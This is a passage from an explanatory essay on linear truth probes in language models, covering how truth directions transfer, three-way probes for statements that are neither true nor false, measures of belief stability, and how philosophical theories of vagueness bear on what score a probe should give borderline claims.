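Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on all their datasets, including the sycophantic lies, and it did well on all of them. They infer that a general direction exists and that training on one kind of truth fails to find it. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis is that a model has some truth directions that work for every kind of truth, some that work for a few kinds and some that work for only one.

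However, a direction that works everywhere may combine several separate signals in the model. Suppose truth shows up only in the first coordinate for facts and only in the second for sycophantic answers. The direction (1, 1) would classify both correctly, even though the two signals are unrelated. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be mixtures of specific ones. This matters for claims nobody can label, because a mixture covers only the kinds of truth that were in the training data.

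### What the weighted cosine measures

Ying and colleagues think the plain cosine has misled people about how different truth directions are. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Their data had 8,192 coordinates but varied substantially along fewer than 200 directions. The plain cosine counts every coordinate equally, including the thousands that make almost no difference to any score. They replaced it with a version weighted by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

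cos_Σ(a, b) = (aᵀΣb) / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

Suppose probe a is (1, 1) and probe b is (1, −1). Their plain cosine is 0. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 99 and 1, the weighted cosine is (99 − 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.98. The probes differ only in the sign of the second coordinate, which barely varies, so they score nearly every statement alike.

The weighted cosine predicted how well a probe trained on one dataset would do on another with an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets. The plain cosine had an R² of 0.56, and only 0.35 in the experiments of Azizian and colleagues.

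The figure of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks. The quantity aᵀΣb is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test statements, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between those scores. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores will also have a high AUROC.

Researchers also can't use the weighted cosine to predict whether a probe will work on disputed claims. Computing it requires a second probe trained on labelled examples of those claims, and disputed claims lack agreed labels.

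### Erasing and steering

Ying and colleagues removed truth directions one at a time to show that more general and less general ones coexist. They trained a probe on all the domains, deleted its direction from every activation, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. Each of the first five directions classified all the domains well. After removing the widely shared directions, they could still train a probe that worked on a single domain, but it was close to chance on the others.

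In a second experiment, the researchers erased everything that a linear probe could use to classify one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked on their own statements but transferred less consistently. A probe might still work on one other kind of truth and fail completely on another. When the researchers fitted a simplified model of shared directions to these results, most of the weight went to directions shared by three to six kinds of truth. Few directions were completely general or specific to one kind.

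A probe can read a direction that the model doesn't use, so they also tried steering. For 1,024 factual questions, they measured how strongly Llama 8B favoured the right answer over a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, using the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Then they added a truth direction to the model's computation at layer 15 and measured the difference again.

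Directions specific to one domain raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which worsens the odds by about 7%. These effects were small, and were largest where the model already strongly favoured the right answer. The test suited the specific directions, because most came from factual datasets and every question was factual. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more than the general one did.

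### Layer, difficulty and instructions

The truth direction varies even within plain facts and arithmetic. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on affirmative city statements classified other affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every true negated statement below the false ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

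The two-dimensional picture explains why. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal fact about how models represent truth.

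Probes trained on easier statements also transferred poorly to harder ones. Some of their statements require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version, which the model can check without really counting, scored only 0.57 on the five-city version. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The harder statements are also longer, so length may explain part of the drop. Still, a model probably can't judge "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment" by simply looking up a fact either, and there is little reason to assume that a direction found on city statements would work for it.

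Finally, Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to the old ones, as measured by plain cosine similarity. AUROC also fell sharply at some layers when they trained a probe with one prompt and tested it with the other. But instructions improved transfer from two-operation sums to simple facts, which was weak without them. With prompts that asked the model to assess the statement, these probes reached an average AUROC of 0.96. A prompt that assigns the model a persona might well have a larger effect than this one short question.

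### Four standards for a belief representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) bears on how much generality to ask of a truth direction. It proposes four standards for treating something inside a model as a belief, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about clear, settled questions that the model should be able to answer.
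- Coherence: it treats a statement and its negation as opposites, gives rephrased statements the same verdict and works for combinations such as "A and B".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

Accuracy alone can't identify a belief because researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, as Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023. Uniformity is supposed to help with unsettled questions, because if the same method of reading beliefs works everywhere we can check it, we have some reason to trust it where we can't.

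They don't require a single direction at a single layer. A method that read harder claims from later layers would still count as uniform if a theory specified in advance which layer to use, but a direction whose sign flipped from one subject to another would not. The results of Poulis and colleagues suggest that a theory of which layer to use is needed even for claims about cities and sums.

A single truth direction for facts, morals and forecasts would have to do different things for each. On settled facts, researchers can use labels to check whether the direction transfers. For forecasts, the direction would have to rank claims by the probability the model assigns them. "At least 1 mm of rain will fall in Riga on 1 June 2030" should score above the same claim about 500 mm and below the claim that Riga will still be in Latvia that day. Researchers could check such scores once the dates had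 passed.

Disputed moral claims will never come with an answer key of that kind, but we can check coherence without one. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, yet we can still check that a model doesn't treat "even" and "odd" as both true. Likewise, a probe that gives "Eating meat is wrong" a high score should give "Eating meat is not wrong" a low one. Passing this check would not be enough to show that the probe tracks truth, since it could be tracking popular belief, which can also be coherent.

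Moral claims may not need to share a direction with factual claims. If "Eating meat is wrong" expresses an attitude rather than states a fact, it might make sense for a model to represent it separately from factual claims. A shared direction also wouldn't prove that moral claims can be true.

The general direction that Ying and colleagues found comes closest to uniformity, but adding it made the model's answers slightly worse, while adding most of the specific directions improved them. So far, then, the direction with the best evidence for uniformity is not one of those with the best evidence for use, though these results come from one 8B model answering factual questions. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing use by pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and checking whether it stops recommending an umbrella in the rain. This test would adapt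 well to moral claims. Researchers could push the representation of "Eating meat is wrong" towards true and check whether the model suggests different meals.

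## What does a probe do with statements that are neither true nor false?

A two-way probe has to classify nearly every sentence as true or false, because a score of p for "true" leaves 1 − p for "false". If a model has no information about a claim, both scores should be low, but they can't be because they add up to 1.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe with a third class for statements that are neither true nor false, and tested it on 16 open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They reject three assumptions behind most earlier probes: that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single axis, that human labels match what the model has learned, and that the last token contains the information a probe needs.

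They define the third class in terms of the model's knowledge, K. A statement φ counts as true for the model if P(φ | K) reaches some threshold, and as false if P(¬φ | K) reaches another, where ¬φ is the negation of φ. If both probabilities fall short, the statement is neither. Because this definition depends on what the model knows, "neither" can apply to a claim with a definite answer, such as the earlier one about Bissau.

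### Letting a two-way probe abstain

The simplest fix is to have a two-way probe give no answer when a score falls within some cutoff distance of the boundary. Conformal prediction is a general statistical method for setting that cutoff. It replaces the single answer with a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the right label at least a chosen share of the time, here 90%.

The method needs some labelled statements that played no part in training, called the calibration set. For each one, compute how badly it fits its own label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use exp(−y·s) for two-way probes, where s is the score and y is 1 for true and −1 for false, so the misfit is large when the score is on the wrong side. Then try both labels on the new sentence, and keep a label if

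(1 + k) / (1 + n) > 0.1

where n is the number of calibration statements and k is how many of them fit their own labels at least as badly as the new sentence fits the label on trial.

With 19 calibration statements, a label survives if k is at least 2. Suppose the two worst-fitting calibration statements score 0.5 and 1 away from the boundary, on the correct side. Then "true" survives for scores of 1 or more and "false" for scores of −1 or less. A score in between loses both labels, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count this empty set as "neither". If the two worst-fitting statements were instead on the wrong side, by 2 and by 1, every score between −1 and 1 would keep both labels, which they also count as "neither".

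Either way, the method only marks off a band in the middle of the axis. The point (5, 9) in the earlier two-dimensional example resembled neither group, but conformal prediction would give it the single label "true" because its very high score fits that label well.

The guarantee also holds only if new statements come from the same source as the calibration set. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad calibrated their two-way probes on true and false statements only, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to statements that are neither.

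### Invented cities, drugs and words

They invented names to get statements that no model could have learned. A program learned which groups of letters tend to follow one another in real city names and generated 500 new names. They dropped those that appeared in a geographical database, which left 310. They then dropped those for which a Google search found a real city with almost the same spelling, which left 219. They made up countries, drugs, diseases and nouns in much the same way.

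| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of a neither statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical Indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word Definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

Two-way probes did badly on statements that are neither true nor false, even with conformal prediction. In Llama-3-8B, the mean-difference probe classified 66% of the statements about invented cities as true, 17% as false and 17% as neither. It also classified 8% of the true statements as neither.

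Probes classified the statements as mostly true in some models and mostly false in others. The same kind of probe classified 66% of the statements about invented cities as false in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, but 79% as true in the chat version. The two-direction classifier of Bürger and colleagues classified 100% of them as false in the base version and 98% as true in the chat version.

If "Staakess is located in Marbate" is false because there is no city of Staakess, then "Staakess is not located in Marbate" should be true. Half of the neither statements contain "not", so a probe that labels them all false, or nearly all true, isn't following that rule. Asking the models directly didn't reliably help either. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct labeled 94% of the invented-word statements false, which must include most of the negated ones.

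### How the three-way probe works

The three-way probe is called sAwMIL, for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. It reads every token in a sentence instead of only the last. The label belongs to the sentence as a whole, and the training has to work out which tokens carry the signal. For a probe that separates true statements from everything else, this takes three stages:

1. Fit a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups. Every token in a false or neither sentence should score −1 or less. In a true sentence of n tokens, only the average has to reach (2 − n)/n. For six tokens that is −0.67, the average if one token scores 1 and the other five score −1.
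2. Score all the tokens in the true sentences. Relabel the highest-scoring ones as positive, provided they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Relabel the rest as negative.
3. Fit an ordinary SVM to the relabelled tokens.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train an "is-false" and an "is-neither" probe in the same way. They then rescale the three scores to z₁, z₂ and z₃ and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function:

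p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

The last step is conformal prediction, where the misfit of a label is now (1 − (p − q))/2. Here p is that label's probability and q is the highest probability among the other labels. If a sentence gets 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither, the misfits are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.8. The probe abstains unless conformal prediction keeps exactly one label.

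### Is there a third signal?

The three-way probe worked well on new statements from the dataset it was trained on. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measure its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Without abstentions, sAwMIL averaged 0.96 on cities, 0.79 on drugs and 0.87 on words. The mean-difference probe with conformal prediction scored 0.66, 0.54 and 0.41 in Llama-3-8B.

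That comparison favors sAwMIL because the two-way probes' training data included no statements that were neither true nor false. A plain three-way SVM on the last token did about as well as sAwMIL in that setting, so much of the improvement probably comes from the third label. Using every token helped more when the probe had to process a whole sentence with no indication of where the claim became complete.

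The third signal also carried over between subjects, though unevenly. Probes trained on words scored 0.90 on cities, while probes trained on cities scored only 0.62 on drugs. So the models represent statements that are neither true nor false differently from true and false ones, and the difference isn't confined to one dataset. It is less clear what the difference consists of, because only the neither statements contain invented names, and a probe that merely detected unfamiliar names would carry over as well.

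Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. The is-true and is-false directions were not exact opposites. They had an effective rank of about 1.93, where 1 means that the two directions lie on a single line and 2 means that they are at right angles and equally long.

The third class alone could produce that number. If the average true statement is at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0) and the average statement that is neither at (0, 1.73), all three are equally far apart, and truth and falsehood are mirror images. But an is-true probe also has to separate true statements from those that are neither, so its direction tilts away from the neither group. The direction from the average of the other two groups to the true group is (1.5, −0.87), and the corresponding direction for the false group is (−1.5, −0.87). Their cosine is −0.5,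 and their effective rank under the usual definition is 1.93. The exact match is probably luck, but we might see 1.93 even if truth and falsehood were perfectly symmetric.

The steering experiment gives stronger evidence that models use the signal a probe finds, but only for the truth direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activation just before the word that completes a claim, then compared the effect on the right word with the effect on a random one. At the larger of two doses, shifts along sAwMIL's is-true direction had a selective effect in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 24 for the mean-difference direction. They didn't steer along the is-neither direction, so we don't yet know whether models use that signal.

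### Moving the boundary on purpose

If unfamiliar names matter, statements about familiar fictional things should give different results from statements with invented names. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared the two in 21 models. Their fictional statements include "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which models have probably encountered because the place comes from a popular cartoon. They also made two sets of invented names, one with the letter patterns of real names and one with those of fictional names, to make it less likely that odd spelling alone explained the results.

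They first trained the sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they took one group of statements that are neither true nor false, relabelled them as true, and retrained the probe. They measured the share of real truths that the probe had accepted before and now rejected, which they call the retraction rate. In a parallel experiment, they gave the model 100 statements from the same group, followed by a question asking whether a real truth was true, false or neither.

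With prompting, the invented statements led to higher retraction rates than the fictional ones. On cities, the median rate was 51% and 53% for the two invented sets, against 27% for the fictional set. On words, it was 49% and 67%, against 34%. This fits the idea that unfamiliar material makes a model's answers less stable, but a hundred lines about nonexistent cities in the prompt may simply make the model more likely to answer as if the next city doesn't exist either.

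The probes hardly changed. Retraction rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for drugs and 8% for words, and the invented statements didn't consistently disrupt the probes more than the fictional ones did. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can often add a new group of statements to the "true" side while keeping most of the old group there, so these low rates don't prove that beliefs are stable.

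Dies and colleagues also examined which true statements the models and probes stopped treating as true. They grouped these retracted statements, had a language model suggest what each group had in common, and reviewed the suggestions by hand. Rare words such as "ptomaine" came up in 15 of the 21 models, borderline relationships such as that between canola and oil in 12, and places with a disputable political status, such as a village in Guam, in 6. This is the closest either study gets to vague and contested claims. A retraction could be due to an obscure word or a blurred category, and we can't tell which from the retraction rate alone. Dies and colleagues suggest testing disputed claims next.

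### A graded measure of stability

A follow-up study asks how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, treat a verdict of "true" from sAwMIL as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspended belief. The stability of a belief P is then

γ(P) = share of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t

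where x runs over every other statement in the same dataset that the model believes or suspends belief about. They estimate Pr(P | x) by probing a sentence of the form "Given x, P". The threshold t is the lowest "true" probability among the statements that the probe labels true. If P stays above t for 176 out of 200 such statements, its stability is 0.88.

That is also the typical value for cities across the 12 models, which range from 3 to 72 billion parameters. For drugs it was 0.71, and for words 0.74. A belief's probability alone accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability, so the measure adds information that probability doesn't capture.

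It is less certain whether stability predicts behaviour. The team paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, then had a simulated user challenge each belief three times. On average, the model's support for the less stable belief moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36, and entirely below zero in one.

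"Suspended belief" naturally describes a model's attitude to claims about Staakess, one of the invented names the study uses in its "neither" statements. It less naturally describes someone's attitude to whether a man of 178 cm is tall. People who suspend belief are usually missing some information, but there may be no missing information that would settle whether the man is tall.

### Unknown and indeterminate

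The experiments therefore don't show whether a model represents indeterminate claims in the same way as claims that are unknown to it. A model has no evidence either way about Staakess. It has probably read a great deal relevant to the 178 cm man, including texts that call men of that height tall and texts that don't. Both claims could meet the definition of "neither" because they lack enough support to count as true or false, but a model may represent a lack of evidence differently from conflicting evidence or a blurred category.

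We can see the problem by separating how familiar the words are from whether the claim has a settled answer:

| | Settled | Not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar words | Riga is in Latvia. | A man of 178 cm is tall. |
| Invented names | If Staakess is in Marbate, then Staakess is in Marbate. | Staakess is in Marbate. |

The training data for sAwMIL come from the top-left and bottom-right cells. A detector of unfamiliar names would do as well on these data as a detector of unsettled claims, so the identification problem arises again. Statements from the other two cells would distinguish the two detectors. The sentence beginning with "If" is true whatever the names refer to, so if the is-neither probe fires on that sentence but not on the one about the 178 cm man, it is detecting unfamiliar names.

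Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran their probes on a sentence that makes no factual claim, and the is-neither probe did not fire. This is one sentence in one model, but it hints that the probe detects something narrower than a general lack of truth value, so it may not fire on every sentence that is neither true nor false.

A three-way probe is little better than a two-way one if its "neither" signal doesn't respond to a vague or disputed claim. The softmax makes the three probabilities add up to 1, so whatever "neither" doesn't receive goes to "true" and "false". Conformal prediction may flag the claim if those two probabilities are close, but its guarantee doesn't cover sentences unlike the calibration statements.

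Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are only a stand-in, and that someone still has to check whether they capture how models represent ambiguous or context-dependent facts. They suggest, among other things, using statements about events after a model's training ended. These would have familiar names but answers the model can't know, which would help separate "unknown" from "unfamiliar". However, they would still have definite answers. The 1,200 or so CommonClaim statements that both contractors labelled "neither" may be a better source of claims without definite answers.

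Researchers could also train a probe on borderline cases, giving them either a separate label or a target halfway between true and false. They would first have to decide what the right answer for a borderline case is, and philosophers disagree about whether such claims lack a truth value.

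## What score would be right for a borderline case?

Training a probe on "A man of 178 cm is tall" requires a target score. Depending on which philosophical theory is right, that score could be 1 or 0 with nobody able to find out which, 0.5, a value that changes with the context, or 0 for both the sentence and its negation. Another theory says the sentence has no truth value. Most of these theories began as attempts to solve the ancient sorites paradox.

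### The sorites paradox

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC. His version was about a heap of grain (*soros* in Greek), but it works just as well with heights in steps of 1 cm:

1. A man of 205 cm is tall.
2. If a man of 205 cm is tall, then a man of 204 cm is tall.
3. If a man of 204 cm is tall, then a man of 203 cm is tall.
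4. The premises continue in this way down to number 56: if a man of 151 cm is tall, then a man of 150 cm is tall.

Therefore, a man of 150 cm is tall.

The argument applies one rule 55 times, inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B". The first premise is plainly true. Each of the others looks right because 1 cm seems too little to separate a tall man from one who isn't. But the conclusion is false. The argument also works in reverse, starting from "A man of 150 cm is not tall" and concluding that a man of 205 cm isn't tall either.

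A few philosophers accept a version of this. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler argued in 1979 that words like "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. If "tall" is such a word, a probe should give 0 even to the claim that the 205 cm man is tall. Nearly all other philosophers look for a faulty premise or step in the argument.

### Vagueness, ambiguity, generality and ignorance

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, uses three invented words for numbers to distinguish vagueness from ambiguity and generality. The first word, "nice", applies to numbers above 15 and doesn't apply to numbers below 13. The rules don't cover 13, 14 or 15, so the word is vague. The second is ambiguous because it has two competing definitions, "above 15" and "above 14". The third just means "above 15", which is general, since it covers infinitely many numbers without distinguishing between them, but precise. Soames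 (2023), in *The Possibility of Partial Definition*, thinks that real vague words are like the first, with rules for when they apply and rules for when they don't, but none for the remaining cases.

Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, call a general term such as "taller than 185 cm" coarse-grained but precise, because it sorts every height into one of two groups. Vagueness also differs from ordinary ignorance, since measuring someone can settle a doubt about their height but not a doubt about whether that height counts as tall.

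"Tall" also depends on the comparison group, since a man of 178 cm is short for a basketball player. Fixing the group removes that variation but not the vagueness, so from here on the group is adult men in one country.

An example with invented figures lets us compare the theories on one case. Suppose the way people use "tall" leaves ten possible cut-offs open, one at each centimetre from 174 cm to 183 cm, and a man is tall by a given cut-off if he is at least that height. A man of 178 cm is then tall by five of the ten cut-offs, and a man of 177 cm by four. A man of 183 cm is tall by all ten, and a man of 173 cm by none.

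### Epistemicism

Epistemicists hold that exactly one of the ten cut-offs is correct and that nobody can know which. If the correct cut-off is 176 cm, the man of 178 cm is tall, and the premise that leads from 176 cm to 175 cm is false.

The best-known defence of the view that vague words have sharp but unknowable cut-offs is Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson thinks that speakers' use of a word fixes its cut-off, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. We can't know where the cut-off is because this kind of knowledge needs a margin for error. A person can know that a man is tall only if a man 1 cm shorter is tall too. If the cut-off for "tall" were 176 cm, someone who called a man of exactly that height tall would be right, but only by luck.

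The right target for a probe depends on whether its score should represent the truth or a sensible degree of belief. If the score should represent the truth, the target is 1 or 0, but no researcher could know which. If it should represent belief, the target is the probability that the cut-off is 178 cm or lower, which is 0.5 if all ten cut-offs are equally likely. This would be an ordinary probability, except that nobody could ever check its calibration.

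Critics object that speakers are about as reluctant to call the man tall as to call him not tall, so it is hard to see how their usage could make one verdict correct. Williamson replies that truth and falsity aren't symmetrical. A sentence is false whenever it fails to be true, so it is false when usage is evenly balanced. It seems to follow that anyone who knew usage was balanced could work out that the man isn't tall, although Williamson could answer that nobody can survey usage well enough to know it is balanced.

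Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, finds the view that borderline cases have unknowable answers "beyond belief". There may be facts about the inside of a black hole that nobody can discover. But Field thinks that once we know a moderately well-off man's finances, there is no further fact about whether he is "rich" for us to be ignorant of.

### Supervaluationism

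Fine treats vagueness as a gap in meaning, so all ten cut-offs are admissible ways of making "tall" precise, and none is the correct one. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. The man of 205 cm is tall, the man of 150 cm is not, and the sentence about the man of 178 cm has no truth value. This theory best suits a probe with a third class, since a two-way probe has no correct output for the man of 178 cm.

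Fine's main argument concerns a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are both indefinite, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the two words makes both apply. If the blob is also borderline small, "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Both compounds join two indefinite sentences, so no rule that calculates the value of an "and" sentence from the values of its halves can give both results.

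Each cut-off makes exactly one "if" premise of the sorites false, and a different one each time. Ten of the premises therefore lack a truth value, and none is false. However, "There is a height at which a man is tall while a man 1 cm shorter is not" counts as true, because it holds whichever cut-off we choose. Critics say that this is the sharp boundary the theory was supposed to avoid. Supervaluationists reply that it is true that some height is the cut-off, but not true of any particular height that it is the cut-off.

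Fine makes this easier to accept with an example of ambiguity. Suppose John went to a river bank but not to a financial one. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on either meaning of "bank", although neither half is true on both.

Machina (1976), in *Truth, Belief, and Vagueness*, raises another difficulty for supervaluationism. If assuming a sentence leads to a contradiction, we normally conclude that the sentence is false, but a supervaluationist can conclude only that it isn't true, since it might be neither true nor false. Rosanna Keefe (2000) argued that such oddities are worth accepting because the theory does better overall than its rivals.

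### Degrees of truth

Machina himself proposes that truth comes in degrees, an idea the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh had already developed as fuzzy logic. Machina imagines that Horatio soaks a flower bed and throws petunias on the soil without burying the roots. "Horatio planted petunias" is then neither simply true nor simply false, but it is truer than if he had thrown them in the bin.

Machina insists that these degrees don't measure certainty. They also don't measure how close a false claim comes to being true. "All crows are black" is false even if only a few crows are not black. On this view, the man of 178 cm might be tall to degree 0.5, and a probe should then output 0.5 to describe the man, even if there is no uncertainty in the model.

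Every premise of the sorites is then true or very nearly true, which explains its appeal. On the standard rule, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "if A then B" has the value

min(1, 1 − a + b)

where a and b are the values of A and B. If "tall" applies to degree 1 at 183 cm and 0.9 at 182 cm, the premise linking them has the value 0.9. Ten premises like this are enough to take the value from 1 down to 0.

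A common complaint about degrees of truth is that nobody can say where the numbers come from. Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, adds that "true to degree .3" is itself a precise claim, so it isn't obvious that replacing one vague claim with a continuum of precise ones solves the problem. Nicholas Smith's 2008 version of the theory has an answer, because it combines degrees with the idea that a vague word has many acceptable interpretations, so no single set of numbers has to be right. A probe's target would then be a range of scores instead of a single score.

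Smith also defends the view that a degree of belief should equal the expected degree of truth. A model certain that the man is 178 cm tall should then believe to degree 0.5 that he is tall. So should a model that thinks he is equally likely to be 150 cm or 205 cm, because ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. Keefe (2017) sets out and rejects this view in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*. She argues that degrees of truth do not explain degrees of belief, and that we shouldn't expect a single account to cover both vagueness and uncertainty. Even if Smith is right, the score from a probe built to this standard would not show whether the model lacks information or the word has no sharp boundary, which is what a user would most want to know.

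### Verities

Dorothy Edgington accepts degrees but holds that they follow different rules, those of probability. She calls them verities, meaning degrees of closeness to clear truth. The verity of "A man of 178 cm is tall" could be the share of cut-offs by which he is tall, which is again 0.5.

This leads to a neat solution of the sorites. Each "if" premise can be read as denying that the cut-off falls between two neighbouring heights. Ten of these premises have a verity of 0.9, so each falls short of 1 by 0.1. In probability theory, the conclusion of a valid argument can fall short of 1 by as much as its premises do in total. Ten shortfalls of 0.1 add up to 1, so the conclusion can have a verity of 0 even though the reasoning is valid and every premise is close to true. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, examines the analogy with an author who has good reason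 to believe each sentence in a book but expects the book to contain a mistake.

Decock and Douven (2017) note that Edgington doesn't explain what verities derive from or why they should follow the rules of probability. They try to explain both by treating concepts as regions in a space and deriving verities from how the concepts relate to one another. A truth probe also derives its scores from positions in a space, but its boundary is fitted to true/false labels, and that gives us no reason to expect its scores to be verities.

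In *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, MacFarlane gives an example that is a problem for any theory based on probability. Coin A is borderline shiny and coin B is borderline old, and each description should get 0.5. If the two are independent, then on such a theory "A is shiny and B is old" should get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That seems too low to MacFarlane, because it isn't irrational to half-believe the combined claim. With ten such claims joined, the figure would be about 0.001. A defender of verities could answer that each extra borderline feature takes a case further from being a clear example of the whole description. That is plausible for ten features but less so for two.

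### Contextualism

Contextualists explain the paradox by how people apply the word. Suppose someone asks Anna about men of 205 cm, 204 cm and so on down, and she switches from "tall" to "not tall" at 177 cm. Diana Raffman proposed in 1994 that such a switch also changes how Anna would judge the heights she has just passed. If asked again about the man of 178 cm, she would now say that he isn't tall either. On this theory, she never judges two adjacent heights differently at the same moment, so each "if" premise seems true when she considers it, even though her verdict changes along the series.

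On a contextualist view, a sentence calling a man of 178 cm tall has no correct score out of context. It could deserve a high score in a prompt that lists men from 205 cm downwards, all described as tall so far, and a low score in one that lists them from 150 cm upwards. Schouten and colleagues counted it against probes when irrelevant text shifted their scores, but a contextualist would expect relevant text like this to shift them.

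Jason Stanley objected in 2003 that the paradox still arises when we leave out the repeated word, as in "If that man is tall, then that one is too, and if that one is, then so is the next". In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", the unspoken second "now" has to refer to the same time as the first. If "tall" depended on context in the same way, its standard couldn't shift partway through Stanley's sentence. Raffman replied that vague words work differently from "now". In "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", the standard for "big" changes even though the word appears only once.

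Others object that contextualists explain why people fall for the paradox but don't solve it, because the paradox is about a series of heights, whether or not anyone is judging them.

### A special kind of partial belief

Stephen Schiffer and Hartry Field both explain vagueness through the state of mind of someone who recognises a borderline case. In *The Things We Mean* (2003), Schiffer distinguishes standard partial belief, which is uncertainty about a fact, from vagueness-related partial belief, which is closer to ambivalence. In MacFarlane's illustration, someone guessing how a tossed penny landed thinks there is a definite answer, while someone looking at a borderline bald man feels pulled both ways without thinking that the truth lies definitely on one side.

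Schiffer requires the standard and vagueness-related beliefs in a claim, plus the same two for its negation, to add up to 1. Suppose a model assigns a 30% chance to a man being 205 cm tall, 30% to 150 cm and 40% to 178 cm. Its standard belief in "he is tall" should be 0.3 and its vagueness-related belief should be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, with the same figures for "he is not tall". If the model instead assigns a 100% chance to 178 cm, both standard beliefs should be 0 and both vagueness-related beliefs should be 0.5. An ordinary probe that outputs a single score would probably show 0.5 in both cases.

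MacFarlane finds the idea of two dimensions of belief compelling but shows that Schiffer's rules for combining claims don't always work. In one example, the four numbers for the claim that Frank is bald and Mary is tall add up to 0.97 instead of 1. The rules also give unwelcome results for men of slightly different heights, discussed below.

Field uses simpler rules. The degree of belief in a claim should equal the probability that it is *definitely* true:

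Q(A) = P(definitely A)

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that a man is definitely tall, a 20% chance that he is definitely not tall and a 60% chance that he is borderline. Its degree of belief is then 0.2 for "He is tall" and 0.2 for "He is not tall". The remaining 0.6 is the degree to which it regards the matter as indeterminate. If the agent knows that the man is 178 cm and clearly borderline, its degree of belief in each claim is 0. But its degree of belief in "He is tall or he is not tall" is 1, because that sentence is definitely true whatever his height.

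A two-way probe can't give low scores to both "true" and "false", because the two scores must add up to 1. CCS scores a statement and its negation separately, so it can give both low scores, but its training loss penalizes this. Scores of 0 and 0 give a loss of 1, four times the loss for scores of 0.5 and 0.5.

Field's rule always gives "definitely tall" the same degree of belief as "tall", which might seem odd because "definitely tall" is a stronger claim. Field replies that *dis*belief in the two can differ. If the man is clearly borderline, belief in "He is not definitely tall" is 1, while belief in "He is not tall" is 0.

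Field also considers a worry that matters more for probes. People who lack information may refuse to settle on one probability. Someone who will say only that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.8 commits to at least 0.2 for rain and at least 0.2 for no rain. The man who is probably borderline gave the same two numbers, but this case involves no vagueness. Field answers that such lower bounds often break his rules for belief in "or" sentences, and that they leave out much of what the person thinks. Neither answer would help someone who has only a probe's scores for a sentence and its negation. That person would also need scores for compound sentences.

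### Compound sentences

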